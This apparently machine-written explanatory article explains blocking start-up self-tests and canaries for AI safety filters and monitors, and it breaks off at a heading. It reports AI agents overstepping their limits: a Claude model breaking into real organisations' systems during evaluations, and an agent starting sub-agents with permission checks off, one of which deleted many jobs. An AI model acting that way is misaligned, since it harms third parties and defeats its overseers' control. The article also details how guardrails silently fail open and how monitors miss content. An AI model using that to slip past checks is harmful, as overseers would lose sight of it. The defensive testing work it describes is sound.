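# Start-up self-tests that prove a safeguard blocks

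## What a blocking self-test is, and how a safeguard can be off unnoticed

A blocking self-test sends a safeguard something it must stop, and lets the system start only if the safeguard stops it. A safeguard here is any component meant to stop or report a harmful input, output or action. Some industrial controllers, for example, will not let a press run after power-up until the operator has opened the guard door once and the door switch has sent its stop signal. The same kind of test suits the filters and monitors around AI models, because they can stop working while the service keeps answering users as before.

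Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a safeguard off unnoticed on some of its traffic for eleven months. From May 2025 it deployed models with blocking classifiers, programs that read a conversation and cut it off when it looks like help with a biological weapon. Until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, the tools in which contractors talk to a model and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the weapon-makers it worries about. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), and the fullest press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic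 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

All this happened because the feedback traffic carried a single flag, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that switched off the blocking. The flag also switched off the logging, so whatever the classifiers would have caught left no record and never reached a reviewer, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pieces together from the same document. The contractors accidentally got an exemption from the classifiers that Anthropic had a procedure for granting on purpose. In a document from about the time the classifiers went live, Anthropic described vetting such users by hand, checking the legitimacy of their organisation and their information security.

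Once Anthropic knew, it had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both good and harmful use.

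This is fairly reassuring, but people only read what Sonnet 5 had picked out, so the result depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic also argued that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon takes sustained work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) doubts arguments of this kind, because someone with a single obstacle left might need only one good answer.

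Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised an earlier risk estimate. In February, while the gap was still open, its *Risk Report* (2026) had put the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon at "very low but not negligible". That assessment had left out the feedback platforms, The Next Web notes, and Anthropic now rates that past risk as low.

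### Reading a silent safeguard

If a safeguard has blocked nothing for a month, you can't tell from the outside whether nothing harmful came along or something did and the safeguard wasn't working.

In engineering, a demand is a real occasion on which a safeguard has to act, such as when the pressure in a vessel climbs past its limit or someone asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen. A latent failure is a fault that stops the safeguard from working but goes unnoticed until a demand arrives or somebody runs a test. A relief valve that has rusted shut is a standard example. Faults that make a safeguard act when it shouldn't are seldom latent. People complain when a filter blocks harmless requests, but a filter that lets everything through gives them nothing to complain about.

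How much an operator can learn from silence depends on how often demands come. Suppose the operator gives a probability *p* that the safeguard is dead, and a working one would make λ blocks a month on average, at random times. A working safeguard then stays silent for a month with probability e^(−λ), and a dead one stays silent for certain. By Bayes' rule, after a silent month:

P(dead | silence) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × e^(−λ))

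If *p* is 1% and real demands are rare, say one in ten months (λ = 0.1), a silent month raises the probability that the safeguard is off from 1% to only 1.1%. If the safeguard usually blocks five demands a month, a silent month raises it to 60%, and somebody should check the safeguard.

The feedback platforms were probably a case of the second kind. Red-teamers were sending harmful biology requests through them, and Sonnet 5 later flagged over a thousand transcripts, so a live classifier would very likely have blocked something. Eleven months without a block was strong evidence of a fault, but the flag had also removed the logging, so there was no record of zero blocks for anyone to notice. For the most dangerous requests, where real demands are rarest, an absence of blocks would be weak evidence of a fault even with perfect logs.

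Other recent faults at Anthropic stayed hidden in much the same way, and people found them through something other than the safeguard:

- Filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of training data had the wrong configuration for several model generations. Thezvi quotes the company's admission that nobody noticed. Staff came across the fault while looking into odd behaviour in a recent model.
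- In July 2026 the company reported, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that a Claude model had three times reached the internet in the course of tests in outside environments and broken into real organisations' systems. The review that turned this up began only after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape by its own models.
- An employee whose AI use no monitor covered set an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) to work on a sensitive computing cluster. It started further agents with their permission checks off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion is how anyone found out, ai.rud.is observes, and with no monitoring record Anthropic cannot confirm its belief that the agent had made an honest mistake.

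### The four parts of the test

A self-test makes an artificial demand on the safeguard at a time the operator chooses, instead of waiting for a real one. It has four parts: a known-bad input, an expected block, an observation of what happened, and a permission to start that depends on the observation. A test that lacks any of these parts is weaker, though it may well also be called a self-test.

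The known-bad input is a test input that a working safeguard must block or flag. The usual substitute is a health check, in which one program checks whether another is running. Anthropic's classifiers might well have passed a health check on any day of those eleven months, because they were running even though the contractors' traffic never went through them.

Somebody then has to write down, before the test, which safeguard should block the input and what the block looks like. The input alone is not enough. Red-teamers sent known-bad inputs through the feedback platforms for months, and no block followed. If anyone had written down that the biology classifier should stop even one of those requests, the first attempt would have exposed the gap.

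The self-test has to show that the safeguard being tested did the blocking. A refusal by the model and a filter ending the conversation can look identical to the user, so a tester who sees only that no harmful answer came back may conclude that a disabled filter is working. The safeguard's own log may not settle the question, because one fault can disable both the block and the log, and guardrail software can lose the evidence in other ways.

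A self-test is blocking when the service cannot start unless the test passes. If the result goes to a dashboard and the service starts regardless, the test is only an alarm, which somebody has to read. With a blocking test, a failed or missing result holds traffic back (the service fails closed) instead of letting it through unprotected (fails open). Some developers are moving towards conditions of this sort. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. A control like that checks what protection an agent has before it runs. A self-test would also show that the protection works.

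Test coverage is the share of a safeguard's dangerous latent failures that a test would reveal. If the chance that the safeguard is dead is again 1%, the test has 90% coverage, and a healthy safeguard always blocks the test input, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.1%. From the same starting point, the silent month with rare demands raised it to 1.1%.

A canary, here, is a harmless input with a distinctive mark that should trigger a safeguard, so that the operator can test the safeguard without handling anything dangerous. Software engineers also use the word for a staged release, in which a new version goes to a few users first, and AI researchers use it for a string that marks a document for exclusion from training data. The research transcripts in the list above carried these marker strings, but people had copied some of the transcripts before the strings were added, and the filters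 were also misconfigured. Running one marked document through the filters and checking that they removed it would have been a canary test in the first sense, and would have caught at least the misconfiguration.

### Three questions about a safeguard

Someone who asks whether a safeguard "works" may be asking whether it is connected, whether it still performs as it did when its makers evaluated it, or whether a determined attacker can beat it. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence on one does very little to answer the others.

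A safeguard is connected if the traffic it should examine reaches it and its verdict takes effect. The Anthropic gap was purely a failure of connection. The classifiers had no part in those conversations, and nothing suggests that they were any worse than the company believed. Thezvi concludes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that the classifiers had never examined their conversation and that they had needed no clever trick.

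A classifier usually gives each text a score and blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Two rates describe its performance. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-block rate. The operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use, and measuring it requires a large set of examples that people have labeled as harmful or harmless.

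A classifier's operating point sometimes changes by design. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on one of its models, Claude Fable 5, because it was blocking too much ordinary science. The company rewrote its description of allowed and forbidden content, made new training data from it, and, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, verified that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%. The old and new classifiers therefore behave very differently on everyday biology, even when both are connected and working properly. A blunt request for a weapon should trigger either one, but a borderline question might trigger only the old one, and a self-test built on that question would start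 failing when the improved classifier was introduced.

A start-up test will usually catch a severe drop in a safeguard's performance, such as when someone has typed the wrong threshold or the server has loaded an empty model file, but it will usually miss a smaller decline. If a filter's miss rate rises from 5% to 15%, it still blocks a randomly chosen harmful input 85% of the time, so a test with one input will most likely pass.

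Whether a safeguard withstands attackers is a separate question, because attackers keep adapting to find inputs that get through, while a self-test sends inputs that the operator already expects the safeguard to block. Evidence on attackers comes from red-teaming and from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each working attack. Much of the protection that Anthropic listed in February 2026 was of this type. Anthropic tested its real-time classifiers through bounties and other red-teaming, fixed the weaknesses it found, and searched for publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. This work was sensible, but it was going on while the same classifiers were absent from 133 million exchanges. It could not be expected to reveal their absence, because bounty hunters attack the classifier they are given and cannot see the traffic that bypasses it.

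A start-up test is much simpler than a red-team exercise, and it would have been the better tool for that fault. The two failures can also combine. In a separate incident on the feedback platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, where the biology classifier was already off. Anthropic closed the hole within a day of an outside tip, and the harm seems to have been small.

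### The kinds of AI safeguard

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a routing flag can't bypass it, but it can still be missing or faulty. Anthropic's February report covers a variant of its Opus 4.6 model with reduced refusals, and a server that loaded such a variant by mistake would look normal until someone asked it for something harmful. The training itself can also have bugs. A bug in one dataset for Fable 5 taught an early version to carry out bad behaviour that it was only supposed to admit to, and the model became roughly twice as likely as a predecessor at a similar stage to continue a harmful answer that someone else had begun for it. Anthropic caught the bug and restarted training from a point before it. Refusal training is awkward to self-test because the "block" is prose that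 can vary from run to run, and something has to judge whether it amounts to a refusal.

A filter is a classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Because it is a separate program, it is easy to retrain or adjust without changing the model, and just as easy to leave out. An input filter can block a request before the model runs, while an output filter can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Testing one does not test the other. For example, if the input filter blocks the known-bad request, the model produces no answer for the output filter to check.

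Activation probes work on a model's internal states instead of its text. As a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list *h* and computes a score, in the simplest case *w·h + b*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from harmful and harmless examples. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute *h* anyway. However, a probe fits only one particular model. If that model is retrained, the same numbers may represent something else, while the probe still produces plausible scores. Each new version of the model therefore requires a new self-test of the probe, even if the probe itself hasn't changed.

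Monitors are programs, often language models themselves, that review what an AI system does and block it or raise an alarm. Some act before an action takes effect and others only afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the second kind. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation it has just had, and it gives a verdict, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. These rates give an operating point, but they depend on the stronger classifier's labels being correct. The assessment comes too late to stop the reply, so the expected result in a test is a flag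 in the right queue.

Many monitors also read only a sample of traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitors for internal use cover some kinds of agent traffic completely, others at 25% or 5%, and some at 0.2% or less. Even if everything worked, a single test input sent down a route with 0.2% sampling would go unread 499 times in 500. The tester would have to send a great many inputs or guarantee that the test input is sampled, and a test with guaranteed sampling would not check the sampling itself. A test that stops at the first flag would also miss true alarms lost at a later stage. At Anthropic, a second stage filters the monitors' alarms before people see them. By thezvi's reading, it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's evaluations it also discarded most of the true ones.

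### A hypothetical service

The following sections use a hypothetical example. A mid-sized company operates a general-purpose assistant built on a language model with ordinary refusal training. The assistant has three routes, where a route is any path by which requests reach the model or actions reach the world. Members of the public use a chat page. Other companies' programs call the model through a developer interface. Several hundred contractors use a rating tool to talk with new versions of the model and score the replies. The rating tool began as an internal test page and still has some of its settings from that time.

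The company has added three safeguards. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. In an evaluation before launch, it missed 5% of harmful requests and blocked 0.5% of harmless ones. An output filter checks the replies for the same content. The assistant can also search the web, run code and send email. A monitor, which is a small language model, checks each of these tool calls before it takes effect and can refuse it. Engineers release new versions of the serving software several times a week. Each release starts new copies of the software, which load their settings from a shared configuration file and begin taking traffic within about a minute. According to the company's design document, all three safeguards cover all three routes.

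## Tracing every route from input to block

Before writing any test, the operator needs to list every route, the safeguards on each one, and the steps that lead from harmful content to a block. A test covers only the path its input takes, so a route that nobody has listed stays untested.

It is safer to trace routes outwards from the model than to take them from a design document, which records what the engineers intended. This means finding every program and type of account with credentials for the model server, which tends to turn up forgotten test pages and internal tools. Counting requests is a useful check on the resulting list. If the model server answered 1,000,000 requests yesterday but the input filter let only 940,000 through, 60,000 reached the model some other way. A count like this would probably have exposed the gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms.

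Some inputs arrive without any user typing them. When an assistant searches the web, the text of the pages it opens goes into the model, and a filter that checks only the user's request never examines that text. The list should also include each way the assistant can affect the outside world, such as sending an email, along with the safeguard that can stop it.

For an input filter on a developer interface, the steps might be:

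1. The server receives the request and unpacks it into fields.
2. A helper function picks out the text and passes it to the filter.
3. The filter scores the text and compares the score with its threshold.
4. The server converts the filter's result into "allow" or "block".
5. If the answer is "block", the server drops the request, returns an error and writes a log entry.

A filter's miss rate measures only step 3. The other steps are ordinary software, and a mistake in any of them can let everything through even if the filter works perfectly.

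### Sending the test the way real traffic goes

The test input should enter where users' requests enter, from the same type of account and with the same flags and configuration. Otherwise it may go through checks that real traffic skips. Fiddler's documentation shows how this can happen with its guardrail (a filter or similar check) for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to many companies' models. Fiddler recommends running the guardrail on every request. If the operator turns that default off, the guardrail examines only requests that name it in an extra field. An engineer who tests with the documentation's sample request, which includes that field, will see the guardrail work, while customers whose programs omit the field have no protection.

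On Anthropic's platforms, the real traffic carried the extra flag, which switched the classifiers off. A test request from the public chat page would not have carried that flag, so the classifiers would have blocked it as usual.

Outside testers often can't tell which safeguards a route has. Suppose a nonprofit asks a chatbot how and where to vote, sending some of the questions through the developer interface, and many of the answers are wrong. The chatbot's maker replies that some safeguards may have been inactive on that interface. The nonprofit responds that it got similar results on the chat page.

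If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards explain few of the wrong answers. But similar error rates don't show that the same safeguards were active on both interfaces, because a safeguard that rarely corrects this kind of mistake would hardly change the rate. Sending both interfaces a question that should trigger a particular safeguard would test this more directly.

The model itself may also behave differently by route, which matters for testing refusal training. Chat products usually put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and they may run the model with different settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat page and the developer interface, or API, within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine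 benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Trying to make the API behave like the chat page, by adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts and varying the settings, changed some results but didn't reliably close the gap.

Most of those benchmarks measure general ability. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour closer to a refusal. They had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations and graded the chatbot's replies. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the chat page as through the API. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT-5 and in the opposite direction, with somewhat worse behaviour on the chat page.

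The models are old, each combination of model and interface was tested in only 14 conversations, and neither team could confirm that both interfaces ran exactly the same version of a model. Still, the direction of the difference isn't predictable, so an operator can't test one route and apply a correction for the others. A refusal through the developer interface is only weak evidence that the chat page will also refuse.

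### Canary contracts

A fault in one of the steps around the filter can keep a request from being blocked even when it takes the right route. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) studied such faults in public frameworks, the ready-made software on which many companies build AI applications. Liao started from repairs that the frameworks' developers had already made, and ran the same small test on the last version before each repair and on the repaired version. A failure was confirmed if the old version missed something that the repaired version handled correctly.

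Liao calls the test a canary contract. To write one, a tester specifies:

- the policy that the software is supposed to enforce at that point
- a known payload, the canary, to which the policy applies
- the one field, stream or tool call that will carry the payload, with the payload absent everywhere else
- what the monitor should receive, which Liao calls visibility
- the decision that should follow, if the monitor is in a position to stop or change something.

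The test needs to check separately whether the monitor received the payload and whether the payload was blocked, because either step can fail. If the monitor never received the payload, the fault is in the code that collects the text. If the monitor received and recognised it but no block followed, the fault is in the code that acts on the result. If the payload was blocked even though the monitor never received it, another safeguard blocked it.

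In AWS's *GuardrailRegex*, an operator can set a pattern filter's action to "NONE", which returns information about a detection but lets the content through. Inputs and outputs have separate settings. "NONE" is useful for trying out a new filter on real traffic, but an engineer who later looked only at the detections could easily believe that the filter was blocking the content.

Liao compared the full contract with simpler tests on five of the failures. Ordinary functional checks passed in all five because the application kept doing its normal work. Checking visibility alone was not enough for two of them, one in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and the other in Haystack, a framework for building language-model applications. In the Haystack failure, the software kept running past a point where it should have stopped.

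### Four ways to lose the evidence

Liao confirmed 18 failures in 11 groups of related projects, written in Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. In 14 of the failures, the fault reached an enforcement boundary, meaning it changed what the software stopped or allowed. Five of these 14 let through unsafe content that the repaired version blocks or rewrites. In three, a tool call or a routing decision went past a configured stop. In the other six, a hook, a limit or a rule update that the operator had configured didn't take effect. The remaining four of the 18 failures affected evidence that a verifier, a safety prompt or a logging channel should have received.

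Liao sorts the failures into four families by how the evidence goes missing. In a carrier failure, the data structure that should bring the evidence to the monitor arrives without it. For example, Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, had a fault that left evidence out of the input to its evaluator. Liao found five carrier failures, and the others were in places such as policy analysers and the code that handles streamed text.

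Adapter failures happen further along the route. The evidence reaches the detector, which may well recognise it, but the code connecting the detector to the block loses the result. There were five of these as well, including the one in NeMo Guardrails.

The four authority failures come from having two records of the same thing. Suppose an assistant is about to send an email, and the software holds both a summary of the planned action and the actual tool call. If the summary is out of date, a monitor that relies on it may approve one address while the call sends the email to another. Liao tests for this by making the two records disagree and checking that the monitor follows the one it should use under the policy. If both records contained the same canary, the test would pass whichever one the monitor read.

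Four of the failures were surface failures, which occur when a framework adds a feature, such as image input or a new request format, but the monitor still inspects only the old text messages. LiteLLM's developers describe a similar fault in their gateway, which accepts requests in both an older chat format and a newer one, the Responses API. Until they fixed it in *v1.91.3*, text guardrails on the newer format had been "scanning an empty payload". A filter that receives empty text finds nothing to block and lets the request continue.

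The cause was in shared helper functions that extract the text for the guardrails (step 2 in the list above). LiteLLM's *v1.90.4*, which applied the same fix to an earlier release line, lists eight guardrails that depended on those functions, including Lakera's and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. An operator who had installed two of the eight in case one failed would have lost both on the newer format, even though a test in the older format would have found both working.

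### A match that blocked nothing

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks, called rails, to language-model applications. One rail searches text for forbidden patterns, such as the format of a credit card number. In the version Liao tested, this detector correctly reported a match, but the framework let the text through.

NVIDIA's documentation suggests how this happened. The detector doesn't return a simple yes or no. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, it returns a small record containing the text, the patterns that matched, and an entry called `is_match`. The framework then had to turn this record into a decision. If a rail's author had not supplied a conversion function, the framework used a default, which NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* sets out in three rules:

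- If the result is true or false, "true" means allow.
- If the result is a number, block anything below 0.5.
- If the result is anything else, allow it.

A record is neither a number nor a plain true or false, so under the third rule the text passes even when `is_match` is true. This is probably the fault in Liao's case. The detector now has its own conversion function, which returns "blocked" whenever there is a match.

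The third rule was the most dangerous of the three. Suppose a detector returned "true" for a match and its author forgot the conversion function. Under the first rule, the framework would allow the forbidden text and block all harmless text, and users would complain almost at once. Under the third rule, it would block nothing, so the fault would stay hidden.

NVIDIA removed the defaults in version 0.24.0. A rail must now explicitly return "allow", "block" or "transform" (rewrite the text), as described in NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list some other silent passes fixed in the same version. The server used to return a passing result when asked to run checks that couldn't run on the messages supplied, and it now returns an error. The software had also treated a check as successful when it couldn't parse a content-safety model's answer.

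An explicit decision removes one place where the evidence can get lost, but the routes still differ. "Transform" rewrites a reply only when the application sends it in one piece. If the application streams the reply, showing the user the words as the model produces them, the framework doesn't apply the rewrite. An operator who relies on a rail to strip out phone numbers could test it on an unstreamed reply, see the numbers disappear, and then run a chat page that streams them to users.

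### Putting the payload in one place only

Liao points out that a test that copies one very harmful prompt into every field of a request can pass on the broken version of a service as well as on the repaired one. Suppose a service has just begun to accept images alongside text, and its filter still reads only the text. The filter blocks the test request because it finds the forbidden content in the text, but it would miss the same content if a user put it only in the image.

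Suppose a request has *k* fields and the filter reads *r* of them. A payload copied into all *k* fields triggers a block as long as *r* is at least 1. If the tester instead sends *k* requests, each with the payload in a different field and harmless content in the rest, the filter blocks all of them only if *r* = *k*. Making the payload more harmful doesn't help, because the filter cannot score a field it never receives.

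The canary's position within a field can matter too. NeMo Guardrails can check a streamed reply in chunks. In June a developer posting as nac7 (2026) proposed a repair, *fix: prevent stale action params in streaming output rails across chunks*, for a fault in that process. After the first chunk, some rails received the first chunk's text again instead of the new text. A canary in the opening words would have triggered a block and the test would have passed, but one in the third chunk would have reached the user. The fault affected eight kinds of rail, including the pattern detector.

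A guardrail may also check only part of a conversation. An issue filed for Drupal, software for building websites, is titled "Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message". A test with the canary only in the newest message would miss this fault, even though the model may still use earlier messages in its answer. It therefore makes sense to put the canary late in a streamed reply, and to run at least one test with it in an earlier turn.

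### How much the eighteen cases prove

Liao's cases show that these failures occur in widely different software, but not how often, because Liao found them by searching public repairs for likely candidates. When Liao reviewed a random batch of 55 merged changes (changes accepted into a project's code), none was a confirmed case. That result is compatible with any rate up to about 5%, because at 5.3% the chance of finding none in 55 would still be (1 − 0.053)^55, or about 5%. In a later audit, with the rules fixed in advance, Liao searched 300 recent proposals, 186 of them merged, and found 27 candidates. One was a confirmed failure and three were still undecided.

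The method also misses failures that nobody has repaired, because it compares a broken version with a fixed one. This is a serious limit for latent failures, because the rate of repairs could be low even if many faults remained. On the other hand, eight of the 18 cases involved a new kind of input that the existing policy did not cover. A framework's developers could reasonably call that a missing feature, though an operator who had assumed the filter checked every input would be just as exposed.

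Liao ran the tests on frameworks and their parts, not on companies' live services, so the study doesn't establish that harmful content reached anyone. The 18 cases are mainly useful to an operator as a list of places to put a canary. The operator doesn't need to know how common the failures are, because an extra test at start-up usually adds just one request.

### The routes of the hypothetical service

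The company in the running example has three routes and three added safeguards, which makes nine combinations. An engineer who wants a quick start-up test might type a known-bad request into the chat page and check that the input filter blocks it. The table shows where a canary would have to go for each combination and which one this test covers.

| Route | Input filter | Output filter | Tool-call monitor |
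|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page, ordinary public account | **Filled:** canary in the typed message | **Empty:** canary late in a streamed reply | **Empty:** canary in an email the assistant tries to send |
| Developer interface, ordinary customer key | **Empty:** canary in the request, once for each format | **Empty:** canary in the reply, both streamed and in one piece | **Empty:** canary in the details of a tool call, once for each format |
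| Rating tool, contractor account | **Empty:** canary in the contractor's message | **Empty:** canary in the reply the contractor will score | **Empty:** canary in a tool call by the new model version |

The single test leaves eight of the nine cells empty. Two of these are on the chat page itself, because the input filter stops the request before the model can write a reply or call a tool.

To reach the output filter, the canary has to be in the reply but absent from the request. For the test request only, the company can replace the model with a stand-in that always returns the same reply containing the canary, leaving the rest of the path as it is in normal use. For services built on NVIDIA's toolkit, the server can instead check a supplied reply against the output rails without running a model. This shows that the rail recognises the canary and returns "block", but it skips the code that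 streams real replies to users, so the chat-page cell would still be only half filled.

To test the monitor, the stand-in can make a tool call to send a marked email to a company-owned mailbox. The monitor's log should show that it received the call, and the mailbox should stay empty. If the email arrives, the monitor failed to block it, whatever the log shows, but the failed test does no harm.

Some cells need more than one test. If the developer interface accepts two request formats and can send replies either streamed or whole, it needs two tests of the input filter, four of the output filter and two of the monitor. With three each for the chat page and the rating tool, the total is 14. All of these tests are needed even if the routes call the same filter code, because the guardrails behind LiteLLM also shared code, and it failed for one format only. Testing refusals as well would add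 a fourth column.

The rating tool deserves the most care, because it still has settings from its time as an internal test page. Suppose one of these turns off the input filter for contractor accounts. The test on the chat page would pass, and so would a test through the rating tool from a staff account. Only a request from a contractor account with the usual contractor settings would reveal that the filter was off.

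## Choosing the known-bad inputs

Each of the 14 tests at the hypothetical company needs an input for the safeguard to block. This can be either a harmless marker, such as a long random string the company has set its filters to block, or a realistic harmful example, such as a genuine request for help with a biological weapon.

A marker is safe to store and gives the same result every time, but blocking it shows only that the path from input to block is connected. The filter could block the marker and still let every request for a weapon through. A realistic example also tests whether the filter can detect a harmful request, but it may be dangerous to keep, and once it leaks, someone may train the filter to block that particular example.

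### A harmless marker for antivirus software

The EICAR test file has been a standard test input for antivirus software since the early 1990s. It is a string of 68 ordinary characters that most scanners treat as a virus. It contains no virus code, and running it as a program only prints a message with its name.

EICAR, the European research institute that publishes the anti-malware test file, explains in *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) that users kept asking researchers for real viruses, often just to check that they had installed their software correctly. It compares testing with a real virus to "setting fire to the dustbin in your office" to test the smoke detector. Vendors used to have their own test files, which other vendors' scanners ignored, so several researchers agreed on a single one. EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive and inside a nested archive, so that users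 can check how deep their scanner looks. An AI company can use one marker in the same way, by putting it in a typed message, an attachment and a web page.

To detect the test file, a scanner only needs to report any file that starts with the 68 characters, is no longer than 128, and has nothing but blank space after the string. It doesn't need the methods it uses to catch new malware, such as watching how a program behaves. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a guide from the industry's testing-standards body, detecting the file therefore doesn't prove that a scanner is configured properly or can detect any real virus. The scanner's response to the file is also rarely exactly the same as its response to real malware.

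The 128-character limit dates from 2003. The original definition covered any file that started with the string, so when someone wrote a worm that began with it, many scanners reported the worm as the test file. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. To keep test requests from alerting the people who review alarms, its engineers might program the software to drop any alarm about a request that contains the marker. An attacker who learned the marker could then add it to a real request to hide it from the reviewers. It's safer to drop the alarm only if the whole request exactly matches the test.

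The company also has to decide how the filter recognises its marker. A separate rule that searches for the string is easy to write, and the company can easily change the string. But the rule would still block the marker if the classifier had loaded an empty model file. The company could instead train the classifier to give the marker a high score. A block would then show that the classifier is running and its threshold works, but the company would have to retrain the classifier to change the marker.

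A harmful request with the dangerous parts taken out may no longer be one that a filter should block. Antivirus testers tried a similar approach with simulated viruses. AMTSO considers that approach flawed because a scanner that detects a real virus need not detect a harmless imitation of it. Anyone who softens a test item has to check that it still breaks the policy.

### Real gas for a gas detector

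Before using a portable detector for toxic or explosive gases, a worker can give it a bump test by passing a test gas over the sensor at a concentration high enough to set off the alarm. If the inlet is blocked or the sensor is dead, the alarm stays silent. Unlike the EICAR file, the test gas triggers the sensor's normal detection process, and the amount is small enough to handle safely.

Inst Tools, an instrumentation website, quotes an industry statement that recommends a bump test or a calibration check before each day's use. A detector that fails has to be fully calibrated before it is used again, or taken out of service. ISHN's *The daily bump test* lists OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, among the bodies that recommend a daily check. But OSHA notes in *Verification Of Calibration for Direct-Reading Portable Gas Monitors* (2004) that an employer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring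 the recommendations.

A bump test doesn't show that the detector is accurate. Suppose the alarm should sound at 10 parts per million and the test gas contains 25. A sensor that reads 30% too low will show 17.5 and still set off the alarm. To find the error, the worker has to compare the reading with the known concentration, which is part of a calibration. Testing a filter with a blunt request for a weapon has the same weakness, because the filter may still block that request after getting much worse at harder cases.

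MSA's *Why is bump testing your portable gas detector important for safety?* (2024) advertises a detector with a bump test that needs no gas bottle and relies on the sensor's own capabilities. This convenience may lead people to test more often. But the user depends on the maker's evidence that a sensor that passes would also respond to real gas. Similarly, a company that tests its filter with a marker needs separate evidence that the filter recognises harmful requests.

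A realistic harmful request can be used to test an input filter at little risk, because most of the danger lies in the answer. A request for instructions to make a weapon, for example, usually contains little that would help anyone make one. An output filter is harder to test, because a realistic test item would be a harmful answer.

### A published string that triggers a refusal

Anthropic used to publish a fixed string that would make its Claude models refuse. The string appeared in an early version of *Handle streaming refusals*, from when Claude Opus 4.1 was in use. Claude's classifiers can cut off a reply partway through, and developers could use the string to check that their applications handled this. The string didn't test whether the classifiers would catch a harmful request.

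Outsiders soon found other uses for the string. Aphyr's *Blocking Claude* describes adding it to every page of a website to stop Claude from reading the site. Claude often read an old stored copy of a page without the string. The string also worked only when the page marked it as code, which is another reason to test a marker in the format that real traffic uses.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against an agent built on Claude that was writing articles without permission. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent went quiet the first time. When another editor tried the string about a week later, the agent carried on, and its public code record suggested that its operator had changed the software in between.

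Security researchers worried that the string could be misused. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that an application which stores its conversations could keep refusing until someone removed the string from the history. A dishonest customer could also put the string in a conversation to make a Claude-based compliance check refuse to examine it. This would be especially bad if the software treated a refusal as a pass, because the string would then disable the check.

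According to Frichette, the string had stopped working by May 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer includes it. A company that wants a marker should therefore make its own, keep it secret and change it regularly. It also shouldn't make start-up depend on a supplier's marker, because the supplier may withdraw it and leave a healthy service unable to start.

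Without the string, an operator who wants to test Claude's own classifiers has to send realistic items. A refusal by a classifier returns a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, a failed check on the input returns an error, and a refusal by the model itself returns ordinary text. The test's written expectation should specify which of these counts as a block.

An operator can also have a second model answer whatever the first model's classifiers refuse, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes. The test then gets a normal-looking answer even though the classifier blocked the request, so the tester has to look for the entry in the response that records the switch. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the second model, so a tester who repeats the conversation within that time may not be testing the first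 model's classifiers.

### Graded sets

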